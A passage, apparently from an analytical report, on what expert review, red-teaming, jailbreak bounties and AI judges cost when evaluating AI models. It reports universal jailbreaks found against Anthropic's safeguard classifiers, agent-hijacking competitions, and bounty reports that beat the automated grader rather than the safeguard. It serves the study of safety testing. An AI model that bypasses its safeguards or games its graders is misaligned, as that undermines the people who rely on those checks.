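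The table applies the same 109 minutes to advertised rates, assuming that every vendor pays out two thirds of its revenue, as Mercor does. The last column covers the 1,980 comparisons needed to evaluate one model on GDPval's 220 public tasks.

| Contractor rate | Buyer price per hour | One review | One model on GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $36 | $65 | $129,000 |
| $90 | $135 | $245 | $486,000 |
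| $300 | $450 | $818 | $1.6 million |

These totals are probably somewhat high. The 109 minutes is how long a reviewer took when first seeing a task, and reviewing a second piece of work on the same task should be faster because the reviewer already knows the request and its reference files. If every comparison took one hour, the middle row's total would fall to $267,000. But the totals exclude the cost of building the test. The 1,320 tasks in the full set went through an average of five human reviews each before anyone used them to grade a model.

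Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, at an estimated cost of $361. Reviewing it took about 27% as long. A generalist choosing between two chatbot answers can rely on a quick impression, but an accountant checking a spreadsheet has to redo part of the calculation.

Serious failures are expensive to find at these prices. Other experts re-examined the cases where GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had lost to the human professional, and rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and at most 1.8% of its work was catastrophic. A developer reviewing work at random would need about 55 reviews to find one such case, which would cost more than $13,000 at $245 per review. Finding each case would cost even more with a model that made fewer errors.

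### Rubrics as stored expert time

A model can apply an expert's rubric to any number of answers to the same question, whereas an expert's comparison of two answers covers only those two. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has physician-written rubrics for 5,000 realistic health conversations. Each criterion in a rubric is worth between −10 and +10 points. One awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another deducts 8 for advising a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A model grades the answer against each criterion, and the score is the sum of the points for the criteria met divided by the highest possible total.

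Researchers without clinical expertise have since used the physicians' work. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent HealthBench questions to Google and graded 3,474 of its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. They considered manual grading infeasible and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for all 41,180 verdicts. At one minute per verdict, a physician would have needed 686 hours, which would cost about $93,000 at $135 an hour. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Where a rubric anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it.

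A rubric saves money if it is used to grade enough answers. Suppose a physician spends two hours writing one, which costs $270, and a model applies it for five cents an answer. If a physician would otherwise spend 12 minutes reviewing each answer, at $27, the rubric is cheaper once there are more than ten answers. Over 1,000 answers, the total cost is 32 cents an answer. Using more physicians raises the starting cost. In *HealthBench Professional*, a later OpenAI benchmark built on conversations with clinicians, at least three physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases. Even one hour from each of three physicians would cost $405 at the same rate.

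The saving depends on reusing the same questions. In evaluation, a developer can put the same 5,000 conversations to every new model. The saving is much smaller in monitoring, because users keep asking new questions for which nobody has written a rubric. General criteria, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care, can apply to many conversations, but they can't be used to detect a wrong dose of a particular drug.

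Someone also has to check the model that applies the rubric. HealthBench includes 60,896 physician verdicts for this purpose, which would cost about $137,000 at one minute each. Agnoli and colleagues reused these too. On a sample of 3,000 graded examples, GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians scored 0.707, where 1 is perfect, while the physicians' agreement with one another scored 0.681. But the physician verdicts cover only 34 general criteria, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the model applies criteria written for single questions, which were also used to grade the overviews.

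A rubric can also miss a dangerous answer, because the answer loses no points for an error the physician didn't foresee. About 30% of the criteria in the Google study described content to avoid, and the 22.2% figure covers only overviews whose rubric listed a specific bad claim.

The total score can hide even an error that the rubric names. An answer that earns 45 of 60 available points and then recommends the double dose of warfarin scores 37 out of 60, or 62%. A safe answer that leaves out a few more useful details could get the same score. To measure harm, a developer should count the answers that meet each negative criterion and ignore the average.

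The rubrics do not cover some faults. In a separate check of the overviews' citations, the cited pages supported about 57% of the statements that cited them, and this proportion was unrelated to the answers' accuracy scores on the rubrics. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction.

*GAPS* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, that nobody can tell why a HealthBench criterion has its weight or what medical evidence it is based on. The criticism is self-interested, since *GAPS* presents a competing method that generates rubrics from clinical guidelines, but the problem is real. A rubric contains a physician's opinions as well as knowledge, and both affect every answer later graded with it.

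### Does a higher price buy a truer verdict?

Whether expert verdicts are worth their price depends on how reliably experts recognise a good answer. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tested this on the 60,896 physician verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Each physician only had to decide whether an answer met a written criterion, but the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

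The physicians' agreement rate was 77.5%, but they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. The physicians' agreement was therefore only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

More selective hiring would probably not have reduced disagreement much. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas found no benefit from matching physicians to cases in their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so the test could easily have missed a benefit.

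Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty had no effect, with disagreement again at 13%. A buyer may therefore get more from completing the case description than from hiring a more expensive physician. Most of the disagreement would remain, though, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians being inconsistent, which couldn't be measured because none of them judged the same case twice.

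Experts disagreed much more about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from four models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute calibration session, each psychiatrist rated every answer on a five-point scale for eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. They did not know which model had written each answer.

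The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. By convention, a value below 0.40 is considered poor. Values for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, with likelihood of harm second lowest at 0.161. Across all the ratings, the figure was 0.269, so nearly three quarters of the variation came from differences among the psychiatrists or from error.

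The usual remedy is to average more people's ratings. If one person's ratings have reliability r, the average of k people's ratings has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises reliability from 0.269 to 0.525. Reaching 0.60, the conventional threshold for good reliability, would take five psychiatrists, or 16 for the least reliable factor, which concerned whether the answer made an AI's limits clear. If each psychiatrist spent five minutes on an answer, having three rate all 360 answers would cost about $12,000 at $135 an hour, and having 16 do so would cost about $65,000.

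Jafari and colleagues doubt that averaging experts' ratings is worth paying for. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent but incompatible accounts of what they wanted. One looked first for anything that could hurt someone and was lenient about the rest. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. The third put cultural context first, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. The first psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the third gave 163 of those a 2, so averaging their ratings would give those answers a 3, a score that neither psychiatrist thought was right.

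For the same reason, Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration or having experts resolve their disagreements would help much. As one psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The team recommends publishing agreement figures, recording each expert's clinical approach alongside the ratings, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for closer human oversight.

Their case is strong where the dispute is about values, but the dispute over boundaries is partly practical. A developer can decide, as a matter of policy, whether a model must say that it is an AI. Once the guidelines state the rule, psychiatrists should have little trouble agreeing on whether an answer follows it, though their agreement wouldn't show that the rule was right. The developer would be paying experts to apply a policy, and someone would still have to take responsibility for choosing it.

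Some of the paper's other conclusions need more caution. It stresses that disagreement was greatest on the most dangerous topics, but the gap was only 0.137 points on a five-point scale: ratings differed from their average by 0.598 points for answers about suicide and 0.461 for answers about attention-deficit disorder. The paper also describes its harm scale inconsistently. In the methods section, 5 is the best rating on every factor, but in the results, a high harm rating means more harm. The third psychiatrist, who was the strictest, gave harm ratings that averaged over 4.7. If 5 is best, that psychiatrist thought the answers almost harmless, which would contradict part of the paper's account of that person's outlook. The agreement figures are the same under either reading.

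The contrast with HealthBench suggests that agreement between reviewers depends more on the form of the question than on the reviewer's fee. Physicians who gave yes-or-no verdicts on written criteria differed little in strictness, while psychiatrists who rated broad qualities differed a great deal. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found a similar pattern within one project. When a second actor played the same patient, case-specific checklists ranked doctors and AI systems fairly consistently, but some broad ratings, such as how clearly they explained things, had poor reliability. That comparison used only ten scenarios, and narrow questions can increase agreement by leaving out the qualities that are hardest to judge.

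How often experts agree also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians applied the same rubrics to answers from 11 models. The groups' verdicts matched poorly in about 6% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in over 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. A developer would therefore have to measure its experts' reliability again for each new model.

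None of these studies gave the same work to cheaper and more expensive reviewers, so none shows what the extra money buys. GDPval comes closest to testing experts against one another. When new experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5's work had been judged worse, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings.

A buyer could run the missing test by planting one known error in each of 100 documents and paying for an hour's review of each. Suppose reviewers at a buyer price of $36 an hour find 40 of the errors, for a total of $3,600, and reviewers at $450 an hour find 90, for $45,000. Assigning three of the cheaper reviewers to each document would find about 78 errors for $10,800, provided their misses are independent. That might be the best option for catching misquoted figures or missing clauses, but all three would miss a drug interaction that only a pharmacist would recognise.

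## What red-teaming costs

Red-teamers look for faults that may not exist, so a developer can pay for months of work and find nothing to fix. A quoted price therefore means little without its unit, which can be an hour of work, an attempt, or a fault found. An attempt is one try at making the model misbehave, whether or not it works. The price per fault found is the total bill divided by the number of attempts that worked.

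### The three prices in 2022

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers in the United States try to get harmful replies from Anthropic's models in conversation. The 38,961 attempts cost at least $60,000 in pay, or $1.54 each. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of $1.30 to $1.55 per attempt. The lower figure is based on the roughly 45,000 records in the public version of the data.

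Most of the crowdworkers received $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so an hour of their work cost at least $15. They rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful, so each success cost about $4.40.

That last figure depends heavily on who decides what counts as a success. Three other people later rated 1,000 of the conversations. Even when the ratings were reduced to success or failure, agreement among the four raters was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter definition of success would have raised the price per fault even if the crowdworkers had done the same work.

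The attempts also produced training data. After each turn, the crowdworker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, so a four-turn conversation produced four preference labels at about 39 cents each in pay. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering time and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold, to more than $15 an attempt.

Anthropic's red-teaming mostly uncovered faults that a layperson could find. Because pay depended on the number of conversations, some crowdworkers reused one template with small changes. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the red-teaming attempts. None of the attempts tested the models' ability to write code. When a conversation turned to weapons or drugs, the researchers couldn't tell whether the crowdworker knew enough to judge the answer.

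### Why the prices move apart

Two divisions connect the three prices:

price per attempt = price per hour ÷ attempts per hour

price per fault found = price per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

The hourly price is now much higher than in 2022. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for red-teaming and safety roles open to US residents was $90, according to AITraining.jobs. The median was $50 at Mercor, $63 at Alignerr, $95 at Handshake AI and $150 at AfterQuery. These rates are what contractors receive, so if the vendor keeps a third of the price, the buyer pays $75 to $225 an hour, or $135 at the overall median.

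Suppose that in 2022 a crowdworker paid $15 an hour made ten attempts an hour, and 35% of them found a fault. Each attempt cost $1.50 and each fault cost $4.29. Suppose also that an expert paid $135 an hour now uses software to make 200 attempts an hour on a much tougher model, and one attempt in 20,000 finds a fault. Each attempt costs 68 cents and each fault costs $13,500. The hourly price has risen ninefold, the price per attempt has fallen by more than half, and the price per fault is about 3,000 times higher. A developer could truthfully say that its red-teaming had become cheaper or more expensive, depending on which price it chose.

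The second set of numbers is invented, but Anthropic's tests suggest that a serious fault can be that rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of several versions of a safeguard in which separate models monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. Red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets a model past its safeguards across a set of forbidden questions. A fault counted as serious if it worked on more than five of the eight questions in the test. Red-teamers found 13 serious faults in 695,000 queries on an older version, or about one in 53,000, and two in 226,000 on a newer version, or one in 113,000.

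If a query costs the same in both cases, finding a serious fault now costs twice as much. Two faults are too few to rule out luck, but a later version had almost the same rate, with five in 569,000. These rates can't be compared with the 35% from 2022, when a crowdworker could count a single offensive reply as a success.

The four complete successes against the older version took an average of 27 hours each, by the red-teamers' own account. The single complete success against the newer version took 100 hours. At $135 an hour, that would be $3,645 per success on the older version and $13,500 on the newer one. These figures understate the cost of finding a fault because they cover only the hours of the people who succeeded, and a developer paying by the hour also pays those who failed. On the final version, people spent more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which doesn't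 prove that none exists. At the same rate, those hours would cost about $230,000.

### Who pays for the failed hours

Under an hourly contract, the developer pays red-teamers even for the hours in which they find no flaws. A competition divides a fixed amount of prize money among the winners, however many hours people put in. A bounty pays only when someone finds a flaw, so participants bear the cost of unsuccessful work.

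*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives enough detail to price a bounty. Anthropic ran the programme through HackerOne, which organises software bounties. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions their approach got the model to answer. They submitted 113 reports, but none described an approach that worked on all ten questions.

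Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys about hours worked. The paper estimates the hours worked at 4,720, which comes to about $20 an hour. The 90% range for that estimate is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, or $29 to $13 an hour. Reports cost about $840 each on average. Only nine got substantial answers to more than six questions, and the whole payout comes to about $10,600 for each of those nine.

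Contractors paid $90 an hour would have received about $425,000 for the same time, so the participants in effect contributed some $330,000 of unpaid work. This overstates the saving, because $90 is a late-2026 rate for people a vendor would hire, while Anthropic's participants included newcomers. Some of them probably also valued the practice or the reputation. The discount is still large, and it came mostly from people whose attempts failed.

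A public demonstration in February 2025 cost even less per hour. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid the four a total of $55,000 and the other 335 participants nothing, which averages about $15 for each of the 3,700 hours. At $135 an hour, the same search would have cost about $500,000 for one universal jailbreak.

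*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest of these efforts, a month-long competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The prize pool was $171,800, or about 9.5 cents per attack and $2.77 per successful attack.

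| Programme | People | Hours | Attempts | Paid to participants | Per hour | Per attempt | Per finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 2021–22 (Ganguli and colleagues) | 324 | Up to about 3,900 (derived) | 38,961 conversations | At least $60,000 | $15 or more | $1.54 | $4.40 per self-rated success |
| Invited bounty (*Constitutional Classifiers*) | 183 active | About 4,720 (estimated) | None given | $95,000 | $20 | – | $840 per report; no universal jailbreak |
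| Public demonstration, 2025 (Anthropic) | 339 | About 3,700 | Over 300,000 chat interactions | $55,000 | $15 | 18 cents | $13,750 per full success; $55,000 for the one universal jailbreak |
| Agent competition, 2025 (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*) | Almost 2,000 | None given | About 1.8 million | $171,800 prize pool | – | 9.5 cents | $2.77 per success |

The dollar figures per hour, attempt and finding are derived, except for the crowdworkers' hourly pay, which follows from their piece rate. The figures leave out the organisers' costs. The costs per attempt aren't directly comparable, because some attempts are whole conversations and others are single exchanges, which take less time.

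The competition's $2.77 figure also includes many repeats of the same fault. The prizes rewarded the number of successes as well as speed and being first, so repeating an approach that worked could earn more prize money. The 44 scenarios and 22 models made 968 combinations, and counting each as one fault raises the price to $177. The organisers kept 4,700 of the successful attacks for a reusable test, which works out to $37 each. A developer that wants to know which of its rules an agent will break needs the $177 figure. The repeats still have some value, because they show how many ways there are to break the same rule.

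Checking the findings costs money too. In the competition, automated systems made the first decision on each submission, and experts from the UK and US government institutes settled appeals. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company kept its bounty invite-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. A bounty can shift the cost of searching to the participants, but the developer's staff still have to read the submissions.

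### What happens to a bounty when the model gets harder

When a model is harder to break, developers who hire red-teamers by the hour tend to pay a higher rate, because fewer people have the skills. Developers who offer a bounty with a fixed reward pay less per hour of work, because fewer people win, and they pay no rewards if nobody succeeds.

Participants can work out their expected pay per hour by multiplying the chance of winning by the reward and dividing by the hours they would spend. Someone with a one-in-50 chance of winning $25,000 after 40 hours can expect $12.50 an hour. If better safeguards halve that chance, expected pay falls to $6.25 an hour, and the developer has to double the reward to keep the offer as attractive.

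Rewards have risen. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an online critique of these schemes, Anthropic's maximum reward went from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and later to $35,000. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent that worked on ten biology and chemistry questions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for a jailbreak that worked on five biology questions. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 and turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

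These sums are what the programmes offered, not what they paid out, so they don't show the cost per hour or per fault. Participants in OpenAI's programmes also sign nondisclosure agreements, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn how much searching people did for a reward. The programmes that promised $25,000 for only the first universal jailbreak guaranteed nothing to someone who found a second.

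Higher rewards may not be enough to bring in more people. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. In the company's first competition, in 2024, clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it engaged. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and its October 2026 contest offered $300,000, the company's largest prize pool so far. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in red-teaming looking difficult,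 but the falling discovery rates in Anthropic's tests are consistent with his account.

Bounties for other faults pay far less. Quinn reports in a news article that OpenAI launched a public programme for safety problems in March 2026, offering up to $7,500, when its programme for conventional security flaws paid up to $100,000. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the security maximum had reached $172,000 with bonuses by November. The online critique found that the safety programme had rewarded only six findings and that its average payout over the previous three months was $250. At $90 an hour, that pays for less than three hours of work.

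The critique's best guess is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust. It also suggests that too few people may have known about the programme, or that OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. One rule is that a fault should be reproducible at least half the time, with some allowance for rarer faults of high impact. If an agent misbehaves in one run in ten, the fault would normally not qualify, even though it could occur thousands of times a day with enough users.

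### Red-teaming hours in system cards

In a system card, a developer describes a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 external testers and experts. The card doesn't give a cost, but at a late-2026 buyer price of $135 an hour, the work would cost about $675,000.

Red-teaming on this scale would have cost less than 0.004% of OpenAI's research and development spending that year, so money alone can't explain why it took up 5,000 hours rather than 50,000. A shortage of qualified people and limited time before release are more plausible explanations.

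The average comes to about 12 hours per tester. Successful red-teamers on Anthropic's older safeguard needed 27 hours on average, and the one who succeeded on the newer version needed 100. The targets were different, and the 12-hour average may include a few people who worked for weeks, as the concentration of effort in the 2022 project suggests. But 400 people working 12 hours each are unlikely to find the same faults as 50 people working 100 hours each, even though the total hours are about the same.

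The campaigns also produced different kinds of results. In one, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement explored whether the model could help someone plan violence. They compared its answers with those of an earlier model without knowing which was which, and judged the new one safer 65% of the time. Because this result only compares two models, it can't be used to calculate a cost per fault. In another campaign, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to hijack ChatGPT through the services connected to it. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable, so the average cost per notable finding was almost five times the average cost per reported finding.

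OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red-teaming for cybersecurity and biology, and feedback on real use from nearly 200 early-access partners. Those partners were trying the model for their own purposes, so they shouldn't count as red-teamers.

### What automated red-teaming has taken over

Most attempts no longer need a person. For GPT-5, Microsoft's red team combined manual testing by more than 70 experts with almost a million automated conversations across 18 areas of harm. At six minutes each, a million conversations would take people 100,000 hours, 20 times the total for OpenAI's outside testers. At $135 an hour, that would cost $13.5 million.

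Automated red-teaming costs a tiny fraction of that. Banerjee and colleagues generated ordinary conversations and labelled them with small open models for about one cent each, or $10,000 for a million. Attacking a leading model would cost more because both the attacker and the target would be larger, but even at ten times the price, a million conversations would cost $100,000.

Models have mainly taken over three kinds of red-teaming work. They repeat and vary known attacks, which lets a developer run the same test on every new version. When Anthropic tried 10,000 synthetic prompts on a model with and without its safeguard, the safeguard cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Models also write attacks used to train safeguards, and they do much of the grading, including for both of Anthropic's bounty efforts.

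In the public demonstration, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. In the invited programme, the strongest reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than the safeguard. Some of the $95,000 therefore probably went to people who had found a fault in the grader, which was useful to know, although Anthropic had meant to pay for weaknesses in the safeguard.

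People are still needed to find faults that nobody has seen before. A participant in the demonstration found a universal jailbreak within days of Anthropic publishing the 4.4% figure. For GPT-5, automated tests covered the model on its own, while the two outside groups examined the whole product, including its connected services.

The cheapest way to find new faults may be to give experts better tools. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to one of Anthropic's later safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some with automated tools and substantial effort. A buyer comparing bids should ask for expert hours and automated attempts separately, because a million machine-written prompts will make almost any campaign's cost per attempt look low.

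## Choosing between a human judge and an AI judge

An AI judge can replace people in labelling the data that trains a model and in measuring how good the finished model is. A developer should decide on each separately, because the same mistakes have different consequences. If a judge mislabels some training data, the developer can still discover the problem by testing the resulting model. When the judge measures the finished model, its verdicts are the test, so nobody will notice a bias in them unless a person checks them.

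### Training on AI labels

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's. In the first of its two stages, as Liu and colleagues describe them, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts, critiques its answers against a written set of principles and revises them, and the developer trains the model on the revisions. In the second, the model writes two answers to each prompt, an AI judge picks one, and the developer uses those choices for further training. People still exercised judgment, but they did it by writing a short document of principles instead of thousands of labels.

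The following year, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared models trained on human labels with models trained on the same number of AI labels, and the two did about equally well on summarisation and dialogue. But a buyer with a fixed budget can get far more AI labels than human ones.

In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues published a comparison of human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on one or the other for two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations or posts and two candidate answers to each. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared each pair of answers 32 times in shuffled order, and its majority verdict became the label.

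A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, and the team assumed that a human pair cost $1.30. For helpfulness, $1,000 would buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The team trained models on $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 worth of each kind of data, and also on $13,000 worth of human data (10,000 pairs). Another AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. Each model's score was its win rate, the share of these comparisons it won.

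Most of the helpfulness gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, two of the models levelled off and Olmo got worse. Its win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human data from HelpSteer3 made little difference up to $1,000, but at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, though not for Olmo.

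On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, winning 41% of comparisons before any training, and small amounts of human data made it worse. Its win rate fell to 20% with $300 of human data and returned to 42% only with $7,800. It reached 53% with $15,600, well below the win rate from a few hundred dollars of synthetic data.

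Splitting the money between the two sources didn't help either. The team tried spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on AI data. Even at 99%, the $130 spent on AI data bought about 12,700 helpfulness pairs, while the $12,870 spent on human data bought 9,900. Nearly every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's summarisation win rate was between 52% and 56% for every split, lower than with either source alone. The human and AI labels in these mixtures covered different examples, so the result doesn't rule out that having people correct the AI's labels could help.

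Human data also varied in quality. Stanford Human Preferences, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, made all three models worse when they were trained on it. Restricting the data to suitable forums and clear score differences didn't fix the problem. A buyer therefore has to check how people produced a set of labels before paying extra for it.

### How far to trust the equal-cost result

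The study compares whole datasets, which also differed in their prompts and candidate answers, so it doesn't show that the AI judge labelled as well as people would have. With 98,000 examples, a small model may learn what a good answer looks like even if many of the labels are wrong. Isolating the judge's effect would require giving people and the AI the same pairs, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* did, and then spending the same amount on each.

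An AI judge also produced the scores. If AI judges share preferences that people don't have, training on one judge's labels will raise the score another judge gives. The two judges came from different developers, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Two of the study's authors checked the scoring judge on 50 comparisons per task. They agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons, and with the judge on 72% and 76%. On summarisation, they agreed with each other on only 60%, and with the judge on 78% and 66%.

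With 50 items, each of these figures has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. The check also pooled comparisons from different models, so it couldn't show whether the judge favoured models trained on synthetic data. A direct test would have people compare 400 pairs of answers, each pair with one answer from a model trained on human data and one from a model trained on synthetic data. This would cost $520, at $1.30 per pair, and would measure the preference to within about five percentage points.

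Length may also have affected the summarisation scores. The judge's instructions put conciseness and correct format ahead of coverage, and summaries from models trained on synthetic data averaged 92 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 213 for those trained on human data. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the shorter outputs are evidence against length as the explanation, but this assumes a judge that favours long answers, and this judge's instructions favoured short ones.

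The human price of $1.30 per judgment is the least certain input, because it comes from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project and not from any of the datasets used for training. That project paid workers about 39 cents per preference label, and at that rate 10,000 judgments would cost $3,900 instead of $13,000. HelpSteer3's pairs, each judged by several people, probably cost far more than $1.30 each. At the earlier example's $25 per usable judgment, 10,000 would cost $250,000.

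The team tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60, too narrow a range to cover either possibility. Still, 10,000 human pairs would fit the $1,000 budget only if they cost 10 cents each, the lowest price *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives for its own labels. The advantage of synthetic data at small budgets therefore depends little on the assumed price. It may not hold with a different scoring judge, and nobody has shown that it holds for models much larger than these.

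Almost 99% of the cost of the synthetic helpfulness data went on the 32 comparisons per pair. A single comparison would have cut the price per pair to about 0.05 cents and matched the majority 92% of the time. The other 31 reduced random variation in the judge's answers but couldn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Why more AI labels don't remove bias

Such consistent mistakes limit how accurate an AI judge can be as a measuring instrument. The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error:

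mean squared error = bias² + variance ÷ number of labels

Bias is how far the average verdict is from the truth, and variance is how much individual verdicts scatter around their average. Buying more labels reduces the error from variance but not from bias. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance is the rate of "yes" multiplied by the rate of "no", which is 0.25 when half the answers are "yes".

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are acceptable, and the truth is 50%. Human labels cost $1.30 each and have no bias. AI labels cost $0.0102 each but bias the estimate by five percentage points. A budget of $130 buys 100 human labels, which give a mean squared error of 0.25 ÷ 100, or 0.0025. The same money buys 12,745 AI labels, which give a mean squared error of 0.05² + 0.25 ÷ 12,745, or about 0.0025. The typical error is about five percentage points in both cases, the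 square root of the mean squared error.

| Budget | Human labels | Typical error | AI labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | 10 | 15.8 points | 1,275 | 5.2 points |
| $130 | 100 | 5.0 points | 12,745 | 5.0 points |
| $1,300 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 127,451 | 5.0 points |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.3 million | 5.0 points |

Human judges become more accurate than the AI judge once the budget exceeds $130. AI labels are so cheap that the number of human labels needed to break even hardly depends on price. It is about 0.25 ÷ bias², or 100 labels if the AI judge has a bias of five percentage points, 625 for two and 2,500 for one. If each human label is an expert review costing $245, the break-even budget for a five-point bias rises to $24,500. A developer who can afford only 50 expert reviews would get a better estimate from an AI judge with that bias.

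A biased judge can still compare two models correctly if it overrates both by the same amount. The comparison can go wrong when the bias depends on something the developer has changed. If a new model writes longer answers and the judge favours length, the score will rise even if people don't like the new answers any better.

Real AI judges can be off by much more than five points. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that decided whether answers to questions about videos were correct. Its prompt included a few worked examples, and the researchers varied only how many were marked correct. When most were marked correct, the judge's acceptance rate on one benchmark was 29.5 points away from the human consensus. If the true rate were near 50%, three human labels would give an estimate about as accurate as any number of verdicts from that judge.

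Using mostly negative examples didn't produce the opposite error, so a developer who chose examples carelessly would tend to overstate a model's accuracy. Balancing positive and negative examples removed the inflation, but the judge was still unreliable on individual items.

Biases also differ from judge to judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible several models were to 12 biases and found an overall rate of 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's o4-mini was much more susceptible to the length of the answers (about 31%) than to their order (9%), while Kimi K2 was more susceptible to order (25%) than to length (about 13%). These models are all old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better, but a developer that switches judges can't assume the new one has the same biases.

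### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

In practice, a developer doesn't know the judge's bias until people have labelled some of the same items. Those labels can do more than reveal the bias. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a way to accept that the judge is biased and correct for it. The method has four steps:

1. The AI judge labels a large number of items.
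2. People label a small random sample of the same kind of items, and the judge labels that sample too.
3. The developer calculates how much higher or lower the judge's rate is than the human rate on the sample.
4. The developer subtracts this difference from the judge's rate on the large set.

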